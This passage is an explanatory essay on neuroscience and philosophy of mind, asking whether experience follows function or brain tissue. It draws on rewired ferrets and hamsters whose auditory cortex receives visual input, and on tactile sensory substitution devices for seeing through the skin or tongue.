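# Cortical Rewiring and Sensory Substitution as Tests of Whether Experience Follows Function or Tissue

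## What the experiments are meant to test

Cortical rewiring changes the brain's connections so that signals from one sense organ reach a part of the cortex that normally serves another sense. Sensory substitution does something similar from outside the body, using a device that turns camera images, for example, into patterns of touch on the skin. Neuroscientists study both to learn how flexible the brain is. Philosophers also ask whether an animal sees or hears when signals from its eyes reach its auditory cortex. If it sees, the experiential character of its state (what the experience is like for the animal) seems to follow the function that the tissue is performing, whereas if it hears, experiential character seems to follow the tissue itself.

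### From sense organ to cortex

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and a "primary" area is the first part of it to receive signals from a given sense. Fibres from the retina run to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and one part of the thalamus passes their signals to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. Signals from the inner ear travel through a different part of the thalamus, the medial geniculate nucleus, to the primary auditory cortex at the side of the head.

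The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes surgery that rerouted visual signals through the thalamus in newborn hamsters and ferrets. Experimenters damaged one of the retina's usual targets and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the medial geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that supplies the auditory cortex. Retinal fibres then grew into this nucleus, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye.

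Researchers don't rewire the cortex of human volunteers. To intervene in a healthy human brain, they often use transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS. They hold a coil against the head and send a brief current through it. This creates a magnetic field that passes through skin and bone and induces an electric field in the cortex below, which can make neurons fire. Over the visual cortex, a pulse can produce a phosphene, which is an experience of light when no light reaches the eye, or briefly disrupt the person's sight. Researchers can therefore use TMS to study both what activity in an area feels like and what stops working when a pulse disturbs it.

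The technique is less precise than this suggests. In their consensus paper on what the pulse stimulates, *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the brain*, Siebner, Funke and colleagues (2022) warn that excitation spreads from the target to connected regions, so cortex away from the coil may contribute to a sensation. The coil also always stimulates the nerves of the scalp and the ears, which is a problem when the sensation being studied is touch.

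### Roles, realizers and two theories of mind

The functional role of a state or a brain area consists of what causes it, what it computes and what it causes in turn. The physical mechanism that carries out the role is called the realizer. A corkscrew's role, for example, is to get corks out of bottles. A waiter's corkscrew does this with a screw and a lever, while a two-pronged cork puller grips the cork by its sides. When mechanisms of relevantly different kinds carry out the same role, philosophers call this multiple realization.

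The word "relevantly" matters in that definition because not every physical difference counts. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, points out that a steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different realizations, because they pull the cork in exactly the same way. Two patches of cortex might differ only as steel differs from aluminium, or they might work differently, as a screw and a pair of prongs do when they pull a cork. Their locations in the brain don't show which kind of difference it is.

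Functionalism is the view that a state's functional role determines what kind of mental state it is, regardless of what realizes that role. A standard example defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state, and wincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this example as a simplification. According to functionalism, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, even if its insides are nothing like ours.

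Identity theorists hold that kinds of mental state are kinds of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains that, on this view, an experience of pain or of seeing something is a brain process and does not merely accompany one.

Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection to the identity theory in 1967. Octopuses seem to feel pain, and their brains are very unlike ours. If different physical states can all be pain, then pain cannot be identical with any one of them. David Lewis replied two years later that an identity can hold within a domain. Each week's lottery has one winning number, which can differ from last week's, and in the same way pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Jaegwon Kim later defended such restricted identities, and allowed that they would probably hold for types of structure narrower than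 species.

Lewis's reply lets identity theorists treat a rewired brain as a structure of its own type, with its own identities. Their view then survives even if auditory cortex turns out to support seeing. But if they add new identities for each unusual brain after the fact, their theory no longer predicts what unusual brains will experience.

### Four things "substrate" can mean

The substrate of a function is what carries it out. The word is slippery, because "experience does not depend on the substrate" can be a modest claim about brain regions or a very large claim about matter in general. It helps to say which substrate is in question:

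- A particular cortical area. To say that seeing does not depend on this is to say that some other patch of cortex could support it.
- Cortex in general. Here the claim is that seeing does not need cortex of any area, and that living neurons in some other arrangement, such as an octopus's brain, would do.
- Living neurons of any kind. Independence now means that something other than living neurons, such as an electronic circuit, could take their place.
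- Any material at all. This is the strongest claim: the material makes no difference whatever, provided that the function gets carried out. Even a conscious silicon chip would not quite establish it, since silicon might have some necessary property that water pipes lack.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next. If an animal does see with its auditory cortex, then seeing does not require the usual visual area. But auditory cortex has broadly the same types of cell and the same chemical messengers as visual cortex, and it sits in the same living body. The experiment varies none of these things, so it cannot show whether they matter. Biological naturalists, who hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply, can therefore accept the result. They disagree with functionalists only about systems without living neurons, so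 what the brain cases imply about silicon is a separate question.

Negative results are also hard to extend to artificial replacements. If the animal hears when light signals reach its auditory cortex, the area matters in some way. It may matter because of something in its cells or because of where it sends its output. In the second case, an artificial replacement with the same connections might work just as well.

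The literature on multiple realization contains the same difference of scale. Putnam's examples were other species and imagined machines. In 1993, Ronald Endicott argued from plasticity, a single brain's capacity to carry out a psychological function with different structures after damage or during development. The rewiring experiments are directly relevant to Endicott's kind of case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes multiple realization, which concerns actual cases, from multiple realizability, which concerns possible ones, such as Putnam's androids.

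### Müller's doctrine

The question behind the experiments is much older than the surgery. Johannes Müller, the most influential physiologist of the early nineteenth century, set out a doctrine of "specific nerve energies" in a textbook published between 1833 and 1840. Isaac (2019) discusses each of its laws in *Realism without Tears I*. Müller had noticed that the same cause, such as an electric current, produces a different sensation in each of the five senses. He had also noticed that different causes can produce the same type of sensation in one sense organ. For example, we see colours both when light enters the eye and when a finger presses against the eyeball. Müller concluded that in sensation we are directly aware of the condition of our own nerves, and that each sensory nerve produces only its own kind of sensation. According to his sixth law, one nerve cannot take over the function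 of another.

In his seventh law, Müller admitted that he did not know whether the special quality of each sense lies in the nerve itself or in the part of the brain and spinal cord to which the nerve connects. The evidence he gave mostly favoured the brain. One patient, for instance, went on having visions after losing an eye. Isaac attributes Müller's caution to the recent fall of phrenology, which had discredited the whole idea of localized brain functions.

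Müller left open whether the quality of a sensation depends on the nerve or on the part of the brain where its signals arrive. This is hard to test in a normal animal, because the optic nerve always leads to the visual areas and the auditory nerve to the auditory ones. Rewiring breaks that link, so an animal whose optic nerve feeds its auditory cortex should see if quality depends on the nerve, and hear if it depends on where the signals arrive.

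### Deference and dominance

The terms in which philosophers now discuss the matter come from Susan Hurley and Alva Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003). Take two sources of input, A and B, which normally project to two areas of cortex, 1 and 2. Activity in area 1 normally goes with one kind of experience, the A-feeling, and activity in area 2 with another, the B-feeling. Now cut area 2 off from B and let A project there instead. If the subject has the A-feeling, the cortex has deferred to its new input. If the subject has the B-feeling, the cortex has dominated. With light as A and sound as B, the possibilities look like this:

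| Input | Area it reaches | Experience | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (light) | 1 (visual cortex) | seeing | normal |
| B (sound) | 2 (auditory cortex) | hearing | normal |
| A (light) | 2 (auditory cortex) | seeing | deference |
| A (light) | 2 (auditory cortex) | hearing | dominance |

A and B can belong to the same sense, such as touches to the face and touches to the arm, whose signals normally go to neighbouring areas of the cortex for touch. The two outcomes are also not the only possible ones, since the subject could have both feelings at once, an unfamiliar feeling, or none.

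Hurley and Noë argue that both outcomes occur, and they explain the difference by how a subject's movements change the input. Many scientists of perception assume that each type of experience has some place in the brain where the right activity is enough for the experience, whatever causes that activity. This assumption would lead them to expect dominance. The scheme does not depend on Hurley and Noë's explanation. It identifies areas 1 and 2 by anatomy alone, so "the same area" means the same location, however much the tissue there has changed.

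The scheme addresses only part of the problem of consciousness. Hurley and Noë distinguish the comparative gap, the question of why some brain activity yields one experience rather than another, from the absolute gap, the question of why it yields any experience at all. The comparative gap arises both between senses (why seeing rather than hearing?) and within one sense (why red rather than green?). They leave the absolute gap aside. Hurley did so again in *Neural dominance, neural deference, and sensorimotor dynamics* (2007), where she grouped it with the puzzle of zombies, imaginary beings that are just like us except that they have no experience.

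Both deference and dominance presuppose a subject who is having some experience. So even an undisputed case of deference would be evidence about what makes an experience visual, but would not show what makes a brain, or anything else, conscious.

### What a clean test would need

An experimenter would have to separate function from tissue to decide between functionalists and identity theorists. One design changes the function and holds the tissue fixed. Functionalists should expect the experience to change, and identity theorists should expect it to stay the same. The other changes the tissue and holds the function fixed, so the expectations are reversed. Both designs also need a reliable sign of what the subject is experiencing.

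The new input in rewiring alters the tissue as well as its function. In a handout for a talk on their paper, Hurley and Noë grant that rerouting can change the properties of cortical activity even at the level of single cells. An identity theorist can therefore accept that a rewired animal sees and reply that its brain processes changed along with its experience, as the theory requires. Hurley and Noë do not dispute this. They present deference as something that needs explaining and think it compatible with the view that neural properties fix experience.

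Even better surgery could not change what a cortical area does without changing the area physically, because an area that does something new will at least fire in new patterns. Researchers therefore need to decide, before the results are in, which physical differences count as a difference in tissue.

An area's function can also change less than it appears to. A functional role includes effects as well as causes, so an area that receives new inputs but still sends its output to the same places has changed only part of its role. If the old kind of experience persists there, functionalists can explain that too.

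Suppose instead that the experimenter replaces the tissue. According to Mark Couch (2004), anyone who then claims multiple realization must show that the physical states differ in kind and that the functions are the same in kind. In his example, octopus and primate eyes respond to different light stimuli and have different reaction times, so their functions are only similar, even though they seem to do the same job with different structures. Whether the functions match depends on grain, meaning how finely one describes them. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale complained in 1999 that defenders of multiple realization tend to describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Describing them this way makes it easy to conclude that different brains have the same mind.

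The remaining requirement is a sign of the experience, which is the weakest point in animals. A ferret's behaviour can show that it distinguishes a light from a sound, which is evidence about function. Hurley and Noë report that the philosopher Ned Block doubted for this reason whether the rewired ferrets' experience changed at all. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt even that function changed, because detecting a light is such an easy task.

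People can say what they feel, which is a large advantage, but a person blind from birth has no memory of seeing to compare with a new sensation. Even an ideal witness's reports can establish only so much, because a report is one of the effects of the state it describes and so is part of that state's functional role. If a surgeon replaced someone's tissue and preserved the function exactly, that person would go on saying the same things whether the experience had stayed the same, changed or vanished. Reports are most informative when only one area has a new input and the parts of the brain that the person uses to compare and describe sensations work as they did before.

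## Ferrets whose eyes were connected to the auditory cortex

In 1890 William James imagined connecting the eye's nerves to the brain's centre for hearing and the ear's nerves to its centre for sight. He thought that we would then "hear the lightning and see the thunder", an outcome that Hurley and Noë would class as dominance. O'Regan (2013), in *Rewired animals and sensory substitution*, quotes the line to illustrate the idea that the brain area processing a signal determines the quality of the sensation.

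Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later carried out half of this crossing in ferrets by inducing fibres from the eye to grow into the auditory pathway. In April 2000 the group published two papers in the same issue of *Nature*. One described how the auditory cortex had changed, and the other reported tests of how the animals responded when signals from the eye reached it.

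### The operation

Sur's group operated on ferrets one day after birth. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) explain the timing in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*. In a newborn ferret, fibres from the thalamus have not yet entered the cortex proper, and the long sideways connections between neurons within the auditory cortex have not started to grow. Changing the input to the auditory thalamus at this age therefore changes the signals that the auditory cortex receives from the beginning, while the fibres from thalamus to cortex still grow along their usual course.

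Rewiring also has an advantage over depriving young animals of vision, which is how earlier researchers had mostly studied development. Deprivation lowers activity in the visual cortex without giving it a different pattern, so it can show that the cortex needs activity but not whether the pattern of that activity guides how the cortex organizes itself. Rewiring can test the effect of the pattern because it gives the auditory cortex plenty of activity in a pattern it wouldn't normally receive.

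The surgeons destroy the superior colliculus, a midbrain target of the retinal fibres. The sound fibres that the surgeons cut form the brachium of the inferior colliculus, according to Desgent and Ptito's review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, and run from another part of the midbrain to the medial geniculate nucleus (the auditory thalamus). The retinal fibres grow into this nucleus without being surgically joined to it and form working synapses there. Desgent and Ptito list the molecular mechanism of this growth as an open question.

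The method began with Schneider's work on hamsters. He found that destroying the surface layers of the superior colliculus at birth made retinal fibres settle in places where few or none normally go. In one version, the number of retinal synapses in a secondary visual nucleus of the thalamus rose fourfold. Frost, working with hamsters, and Sur, working with ferrets, then added the second lesion. When they cut the fibres for touch instead of those for sound, retinal fibres entered the part of the thalamus that serves touch, and neurons in the cortex for touch, like those in the auditory cortex, came to respond to light.

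The new connection differs from the normal one. In the ordinary visual thalamus, fibres from the two eyes end in separate layers. Angelucci, Clasca and colleagues (1997), in *Experimentally Induced Retinal Projections to the Ferret Auditory Thalamus*, found that retinal fibres in the auditory thalamus end in scattered clusters, with separate clusters for each eye. The fibres may also come from a different mix of retinal cells. According to Sharma and colleagues, most of the input to the rewired auditory cortex comes from W cells, while the visual cortex gets its input from X and Y cells. Desgent and Ptito say that all three classes contribute. If Sharma and colleagues are right, some of the rewired cortex's shortcomings may come from the signals it receives rather than from the cortex itself.

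The operation also leaves the main visual pathway open, from the retina through the visual thalamus to the visual cortex. Researchers therefore have to disable this pathway before they can test what the extra pathway created by rewiring can do.

### What the auditory cortex turned into

In the early 1990s, Anna Roe, Sur and others recorded from the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets and found neurons that responded to light. Each had a receptive field, a region of the visual field in which a stimulus changes the neuron's firing. As is typical in the visual cortex, many responded best to edges at a particular angle or to movement in a particular direction. Some neurons in the rewired cortex responded to more than one sense.

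The group also found a map of the retina in the auditory cortex, in which neighbouring neurons responded to neighbouring parts of the scene. This is surprising because the auditory cortex normally receives input from the inner ear, which sorts sounds along a single dimension, from low to high pitch. The normal auditory cortex lays out pitch along one axis, and neurons along the other axis respond to the same pitch. The retina is a surface, so a map of it has to use both axes.

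Sharma and colleagues then looked for organization at a finer scale. In a ferret's normal visual cortex, neurons that respond most strongly to lines at the same angle sit together in patches called orientation modules. These patches form a larger map, and at certain points in it the patches for all the angles meet, arranged like the vanes of a pinwheel. To see the map, experimenters expose the surface of the brain and film it while the animal views moving stripes. Active cortex reflects slightly less light than resting cortex, so each angle of stripe produces its own pattern of dark patches.

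Experimenters filmed the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets and the visual cortex of three normal ones. The rewired cortex had orientation modules and pinwheels, but its modules were larger and repeated less regularly than those in normal visual cortex, and it had only a quarter as many pinwheel centres per square millimetre. The experimenters also showed stripes to two normal ferrets and found no response in their auditory cortex.

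The resemblance was much closer at the level of single neurons. The experimenters recorded from 42 neurons in the rewired primary auditory cortex and 48 in normal visual cortex. The two groups were equally selective for angle and direction of movement, and fired at about the same average rate, roughly 14 spikes per second. Someone would have trouble telling which cortex a neuron came from by its recordings alone, but could probably tell the cortices apart by looking at the whole map. In MIT News, Sur described the rewired cortex as having "less graceful organization" than the primary visual cortex.

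The anatomy had changed too. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer into a small spot of cortex. Nerve endings there take up the tracer and carry it back to their cell bodies, which labels the cells that send fibres to that spot. In the visual cortex, the labelled cells lie in many patches spread from side to side. In the normal auditory cortex, they form a band running from front to back, along the line of neurons that respond to the same pitch. In the rewired auditory cortex, they lay in patches spread from side to side, as in the visual cortex.

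| Feature | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to moving stripes, as filmed | strong | strong | none found |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | none |
| Patches of labelled cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Direction in which labelled cells spread | side to side | side to side | front to back |
| Regularity of the patches | highest | intermediate | lowest |

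The patches also lined up with the orientation map. In normal visual cortex, neurons with the same preferred angle tend to be connected to each other. There, the correlation between the labelled patches and the filmed modules was 0.73 for modules with the same preferred angle as the injected spot and 0.44 for the others. In rewired auditory cortex, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.47, a weaker preference in the same direction.

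In a series of studies during the 1990s, Pallas and colleagues found that the sideways connections within the rewired auditory cortex changed, as did its connections with the opposite hemisphere, but the projection from the thalamus did not. Desgent and Ptito write that the fibres from the auditory thalamus to the auditory cortex keep the arrangement that normally serves pitch, even though they now carry signals from the eye. O'Regan reports that the experimenters also saw no new links between the rewired auditory cortex and the visual cortex.

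The primary auditory cortex also seems to have kept its old output connections. It normally sends signals to a neighbouring area, the anterior auditory field. Sharma and colleagues recorded from 31 neurons in this second area and found them as sharply tuned to angle as the neurons in the first. Visual processing had therefore spread beyond the primary auditory cortex, though the second area may also have received visual signals directly from the thalamus, since the same thalamic nuclei supply both areas.

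In Pallas's later work, the ferrets' auditory cortex still responded to sound after the visual fibres had arrived, though less well than normal, so there is little point in assigning the area to one sense in these animals. Mao and Pallas (2013), in *Cross-Modal Plasticity Results in Increased Inhibition in Primary Auditory Cortical Areas*, report that the visual input had impaired both the tuning of neurons to particular pitches and the orderly map of pitch. Blocking receptors for GABA, the cortex's main inhibitory messenger, broadened the neurons' pitch tuning more in the rewired ferrets than in the comparison group, which suggests that inhibition had increased in the rewired cortex.

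Accounts differ on how much of this is new. According to the review *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Genes then set up the broad regions, and neural activity partly directs how each area develops its particular features. Sharma and colleagues conclude that patterned activity can instruct the cortex "to a significant extent", and take the remaining differences between the rewired cortex and normal visual cortex as signs of a limit. Makin and Krakauer, in *Against cortical reorganisation*, prefer the explanation that the primary sensory areas were already alike and perform similar standard operations on whatever input they get. They quote the experimenters proposing this as the simplest explanation. They also call it an open question whether the experiment would have worked if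 the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently.

On both interpretations, the auditory cortex of a rewired ferret processes images but does not become a visual cortex in every respect. There is also some evidence that vision influences the normal auditory cortex. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* describes recordings from normal ferrets, made to test whether single neurons there respond to light or change their response to sound when a light accompanies it. Desgent and Ptito cite work in cats, ferrets and monkeys that found such influences, even in the primary auditory area. They must be weak or scattered, since Sharma and colleagues' films of two normal ferrets did not show them.

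### Lights on the rewired side

The findings above are about neurons. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur wanted to know how the animal behaves, and in particular whether it treats light as light when the signals go to its auditory cortex.

Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the researchers rewired one hemisphere of each ferret and left the other alone. A light on one side of the animal then reached a normal visual cortex, and a light on the other side could reach the rewired auditory cortex.

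The ferrets first learned to go to one spout when they saw a light and to another when they heard a sound. During this training, the experimenters showed the lights only in the half of the visual field that the normal hemisphere handles. Once the ferrets had mastered the task, the experimenters showed them a light in the other half, which the rewired hemisphere handles. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that if the animal experiences this light as more like a sound, it should go to the spout for sounds, and if it experiences it as more like the lights it already knows, it should go to the spout for lights.

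The ferrets went to the spout assigned to lights. They could have been using the ordinary visual pathway, which the rewired hemisphere also had, so the experimenters destroyed the visual part of the thalamus in that hemisphere. This left the rewired pathway as the route by which light on that side could reach the cortex. One ferret, whose scores Makin and Krakauer reproduce, had responded correctly to most lights and sounds before the lesion, and its performance did not change significantly afterwards. When the experimenters also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferret's response to light on that side fell steeply, but its response to sound did not.

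The order of the lesions makes this convincing. The first rules out the ordinary visual pathway as the explanation for the ferrets' success, and the second shows that they needed the rewired cortex. The preserved response to sound shows that the ferret had not forgotten the task or become too ill to do it. Presumably it still heard with the auditory cortex of the other hemisphere, which also receives signals from both ears.

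Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur also measured how fine a pattern the ferrets could see, using gratings (sets of parallel stripes) with different spacings. The ferrets could tell these gratings apart using the rewired pathway, but their acuity was lower than with the normal visual pathway. O'Regan's claim that rewired animals perform visual tasks "almost as efficiently" as normal ones is therefore too generous, at least for the ferrets' eyesight.

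Makin and Krakauer accept that the rewired cortex developed new responses, but not that the ferrets made use of them. They object that the animals only had to detect a light. That is a fair description of the test with the two spouts, but it leaves out the second experiment, which used gratings. Fine and coarse stripes can give off the same total amount of light, so telling them apart requires some information about how the light is arranged.

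But Makin and Krakauer have a narrower complaint, which the grating tests do not address. The most impressive discovery in the rewired cortex was the orientation map, and a ferret can judge how closely stripes are spaced without registering their orientation. To show that the map contributes to behaviour, experimenters would need to show that rewired ferrets can distinguish vertical stripes from horizontal ones, and that they lose this ability when the map is disrupted. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur showed more than detection, but they did not show that the ferrets used the orientation map that Sharma and colleagues had found.

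### Hamsters without a visual cortex

The ferret experiment also does not show that the seeing took place in the rewired auditory cortex. The ferrets could not respond to the light without this cortex, but perhaps it only passed signals on, by some indirect route, to areas that had always been visual, and the animals saw with those. Each ferret still had an intact visual cortex in its other hemisphere.

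The absence of new links between the rewired cortex and the visual cortex counts against this, though not decisively. Desgent and Ptito note that several normal mammals, including ferrets, have long connections between the primary visual cortex and other primary sensory areas. Signals could also travel through areas that receive input from many senses.

Frost, Boire, Gingras and Ptito came closer to closing the gap in 2000, with hamsters that had retinal fibres in the auditory thalamus and no visual cortex. These animals learned visual discrimination tasks as well as normal hamsters. When the experimenters destroyed the auditory cortex, the rewired hamsters lost this ability and became about as blind as ordinary hamsters that had lost their visual cortex.

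That comparison, the most useful part of the study, shows that the auditory cortex was as important for these tasks in a rewired hamster as the visual cortex is in a normal one. The rewired hamsters also had no visual cortex to which the auditory cortex could have passed its signals. Structures below the cortex may have contributed, but they also contribute to normal vision.

The hamster study can't replace the ferret study, because it didn't require the animals to choose between light and sound. A hamster could learn to tell two patterns apart whether it saw them, heard them, or had some other kind of experience. The hamster study is better evidence than the ferret one about where the processing takes place, but weaker evidence about how the animal classifies the result. The claim that rewired animals see with their auditory cortex combines results from both studies, which used different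 species and surgical procedures.

### Whether the ferrets see

Accounts of the ferret result differ in how much they claim about what the animals experienced. In an MIT News article, Sur said that rewired animals "behaviorally interpret" visual input to the auditory cortex as visual. The article itself made the stronger claim that the animals "did see". A Georgia State University page about Pallas's work says that the ferrets "could perceive light using their auditory cortex", and presents this as surprising to anyone who thought activity in the auditory cortex must always produce a sensation of sound.

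If "seeing" means using light to find out about one's surroundings, there is good evidence that the rewired ferrets see with the auditory cortex. The lesions establish this about as well as lesions can. It is harder to establish that light looks the same to the ferret on the rewired side as on the normal side.

Ned Block, as Hurley and Noë report, doubts this second claim. The rewired hemisphere might give the ferret an experience of sound whenever a light comes on, and the sound might have a position in space and vary with the spacing of stripes. If the ferret had learned to classify these sounds with lights, it could do everything that von Melchner, Pallas and Sur observed. The experimenters could not tell the difference, because they would have only its behaviour as evidence.

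The spout test was meant to address this worry, since a ferret that heard the light should have gone to the spout for sounds. But the test works only if the ferret chose by how the stimulus felt. Training on the normal side taught the animal which spout to visit for a light, but not what a light on the other side should feel like. Similarly, a person who has learned to press one key for a picture of a dog and another for a picture of a cat will probably press the dog key on hearing a bark, because they associate barks with dogs and not because a bark looks like a dog.

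The ferrets had plenty of opportunity to learn such a connection, because they had lived with a rewired hemisphere since shortly after birth. Whenever a ferret turned its head, objects crossed between the normal and rewired halves of its visual field. Activity in the rewired hemisphere would have changed when the ferret moved or closed its eyes, just as activity in the normal hemisphere did, whereas hearing does not change in this way. By the time training began, whatever the two kinds of signal felt like, the ferret could have grouped them because they changed in similar ways.

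Still, unlike the person with the two keys, the ferret had a competing response for sounds. If light on the rewired side had felt just like the sounds in its training, the ferret would have had a strong reason to visit the other spout and would likely have shown some confusion. Its choice therefore counts against the simplest version of dominance, in which the ferret hears the light as it hears a buzzer. The choice is weaker evidence against a sound-like experience that the ferret could easily tell apart from ordinary sounds.

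A test with two spouts also allows only two answers. A ferret with an unfamiliar experience, neither sight nor sound, would still have had to choose a spout, and the one for lights might have seemed the better match. The test doesn't rule out that the ferrets had no experience at all on the rewired side, either. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to lights they say they don't see, and a ferret can't tell us whether it sees the lights. More spouts would help a little. The experimenters could train ferrets to use a third spout for touch, for example, and a fourth for any stimulus unlike the rest, and see whether they still chose the one for lights.

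The age of the animals also limits the conclusion. In a commentary on the experiment, quoted by Mind Hacks, Nicholas Swindale asked whether the kinds of processing that give rise to experienced qualities are innate to each cortical area or result from a general learning procedure applied to different inputs. The ferrets' auditory thalamus lost its supply of sound before the auditory cortex had received any signals from it, so the rewired hemisphere had no history of normal hearing for the new input to overcome. If the ferrets do see, then auditory cortex is not innately bound to produce hearing. The quality of experience an area produces might be much harder to change after the area has served one sense for years, but the experiment did not test this.

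O'Regan would reject the way much of this discussion frames the problem. On the sensorimotor approach he developed with Noë, seeing is a way of interacting with the world through the eyes, and no brain area generates a visual quality that the auditory cortex could acquire or lack. The rewired cortex takes part in that interaction nearly as well as the visual cortex would, and O'Regan writes that such a situation "is called 'seeing'". On this approach, the changes in the cortex make the interaction possible, but the experience is visual because of the interaction itself.

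This view gives a clear reason to expect deference in the ferrets, because the way visual input changes with movement depends on the eyes and stays the same wherever the signals go. But it can't be used to answer Block, because its conclusion that the ferret sees assumes that visual experience is nothing more than visual interaction, which is what Block doubts. The ferrets' behaviour fits O'Regan's theory, but it also fits a theory on which visual experience depends on visual-type processing in the cortex, since the rewired animals have both the interaction and the processing.

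### Noë and Aizawa on what changed

Even if light on the rewired side does look like light, philosophers disagree about what follows. In the 2009 book *Out of Our Heads*, Alva Noë concluded that the basic lesson of Sur's studies is that the character of experience can vary "even though the neural activity underpinning it does not change". If this were right, the ferrets would refute the view that brain activity fixes what experience is like, using an actual animal rather than a thought experiment.

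Kenneth Aizawa replied that Noë had the facts wrong. Noë's argument assumes that the operation leaves the internal structure of the auditory cortex unchanged, and Aizawa points to papers from Sur's own group that show the opposite. He sets out the disagreement in two diagrams in a short post on The Bounds of Cognition, *Noë on Sur's Ferrets* (2010). He gives the full argument in *Consciousness* (Aizawa 2010), which opposes Noë's broader view that consciousness depends on a whole organism in action and has no correlate in the brain alone.

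Aizawa is right about the facts. For Noë's lesson to hold, the rewired auditory cortex would have to respond to light in the same way that a normal auditory cortex responds to sound, but with a different experience as the result. Sharma and colleagues found that the rewired cortex had three times the usual number of connected patches, spread at right angles to the usual direction, and an orientation map that the normal auditory cortex doesn't have. Even if the anatomy had not changed, signals from the eye would have produced different patterns of firing from those produced by sound. Noë's claim is also stronger than the scheme of deference and dominance requires, since that scheme allows the tissue to change.

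So the ferrets do not show that experience can change while the brain stays the same. Aizawa's reply defends against that argument, but it is not positive evidence that the changes in the tissue made the experience visual. The rewired cortex is intermediate between auditory and visual cortex. As in visual cortex, single neurons are sharply tuned, and those that prefer the same angle tend to connect to each other. But the rewired cortex lacks the regular map and most of the pinwheels, and it still receives its signals through an auditory projection from the thalamus.

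An identity theorist who thinks the ferret sees has to say that the shared features matter for visual experience and the missing ones don't. This may well be true, but it would need support from experiments that alter these features one at a time. The shared features are also among the first things a functionalist would mention in describing what a visual cortex does.

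## Seeing with the skin and the tongue

Rewiring changed the ferrets' auditory cortex as well as its input, so it is hard to say which change mattered. Sensory substitution involves no surgery. In the best-known devices, a camera controls a grid of vibrating pins against a person's back. Signals from the pins travel along the usual touch nerves to the usual touch cortex. Their use changes, because the vibrations now depend on a scene some distance away and the person uses them to find out about it. If the person starts to have visual experiences, then a change in how signals are used can change what an experience is like, without any change in where the nerves lead.

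Briscoe (2015) explains in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution* that Hurley and Noë class sensory substitution devices as a case of deference by the cortex for touch, whose input now comes from a camera.

The assumption that only the use has changed is safest for sighted people in blindfolds. In people blind from an early age, touch also activates the visual cortex, so touch signals may not follow their usual route. But sighted people have visual memories and may picture an object once they recognize it by touch.

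### From the camera to the skin

Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco built their device into the back of a dental chair and announced it in *Nature* in 1969. *Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) gave a longer account. A television camera with a zoom lens stood on a tripod, and the person in the chair aimed it by turning two wheels. Electronics converted the picture into signals for 400 pins, arranged in 20 rows of 20. Each pin vibrated 60 times a second, but only when its part of the picture was bright. The pins were 12 millimetres apart and covered a square of the back about 25 centimetres wide. A white cup in front of a dark curtain would produce a buzzing patch in the shape of a cup.

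Later devices use the tongue, which is sensitive and always wet, so a weak current is enough to stimulate it. The version that Ptito, Matteau and colleagues (2012) used in *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* has 144 gold-plated contacts in a 12-by-12 grid, on a plate three centimetres square. Each contact delivers electrical pulses whose strength the user can adjust at any time. This grid has fewer points than the one in the chair, but users can walk around with it.

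Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, estimate that reasonable performance with a tongue display takes about eight hours of training. Most users of the tactile devices can walk around and avoid obstacles after an hour or two. The most experienced users of the chair had more than 40 hours of practice.

### An approaching object

Suppose a square box stands three metres from the camera and produces a patch four pins wide. The width of the patch is inversely proportional to the distance, so it is eight pins at one and a half metres and 16 at 75 centimetres. The number of vibrating pins rises from 16 to 64 and then to 256. If the box approaches at one metre per second, the first doubling in width takes a second and a half and the second takes half as long. The user feels the patch of buzzing spread outwards faster and faster.

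This pattern doesn't yet give the distance. The width of the patch is w = k/D, where D is the distance and k depends on the size of the box and the lens. At a steady speed v, the width grows at a rate of kv/D². Dividing the width by this rate gives D/v, which is the time left before the box arrives. The spreading patch therefore carries information about when the box will arrive, but a box twice as large, twice as far away and moving twice as fast would feel the same.

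The user can remove the ambiguity by moving. Suppose the box stands still and the user, wearing the camera, walks one and a half metres towards it. If the patch widens from four pins to eight, the box must have been three metres away at the start. In general, the starting distance is d × w₂/(w₂ − w₁), where d is the distance walked and w₁ and w₂ are the widths before and after. Users don't calculate this, but the relation holds every time they walk towards something, so they have many chances to learn it.

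People in the dental chair couldn't walk around, so they had to use other cues to judge distance. For example, when the camera pointed down at a table at a shallow angle, objects further back produced patches higher up on the grid.

One of the experienced users was a blind psychologist who had for years taught students how an object's apparent size depends on its distance. One day in the chair, he felt a patch grow as an object approached the camera, and White and colleagues report that he suddenly perceived this relationship for himself. He already knew the rule, so he presumably had not been using it to work out distances, or at least not in a way that felt like perceiving them.

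### What people did in the chair

White and colleagues worked with 25 people blind from birth, five who had gone blind later in childhood and more than 50 sighted people, though few participants did every test. They found no marked difference in how quickly blind and sighted people learned.

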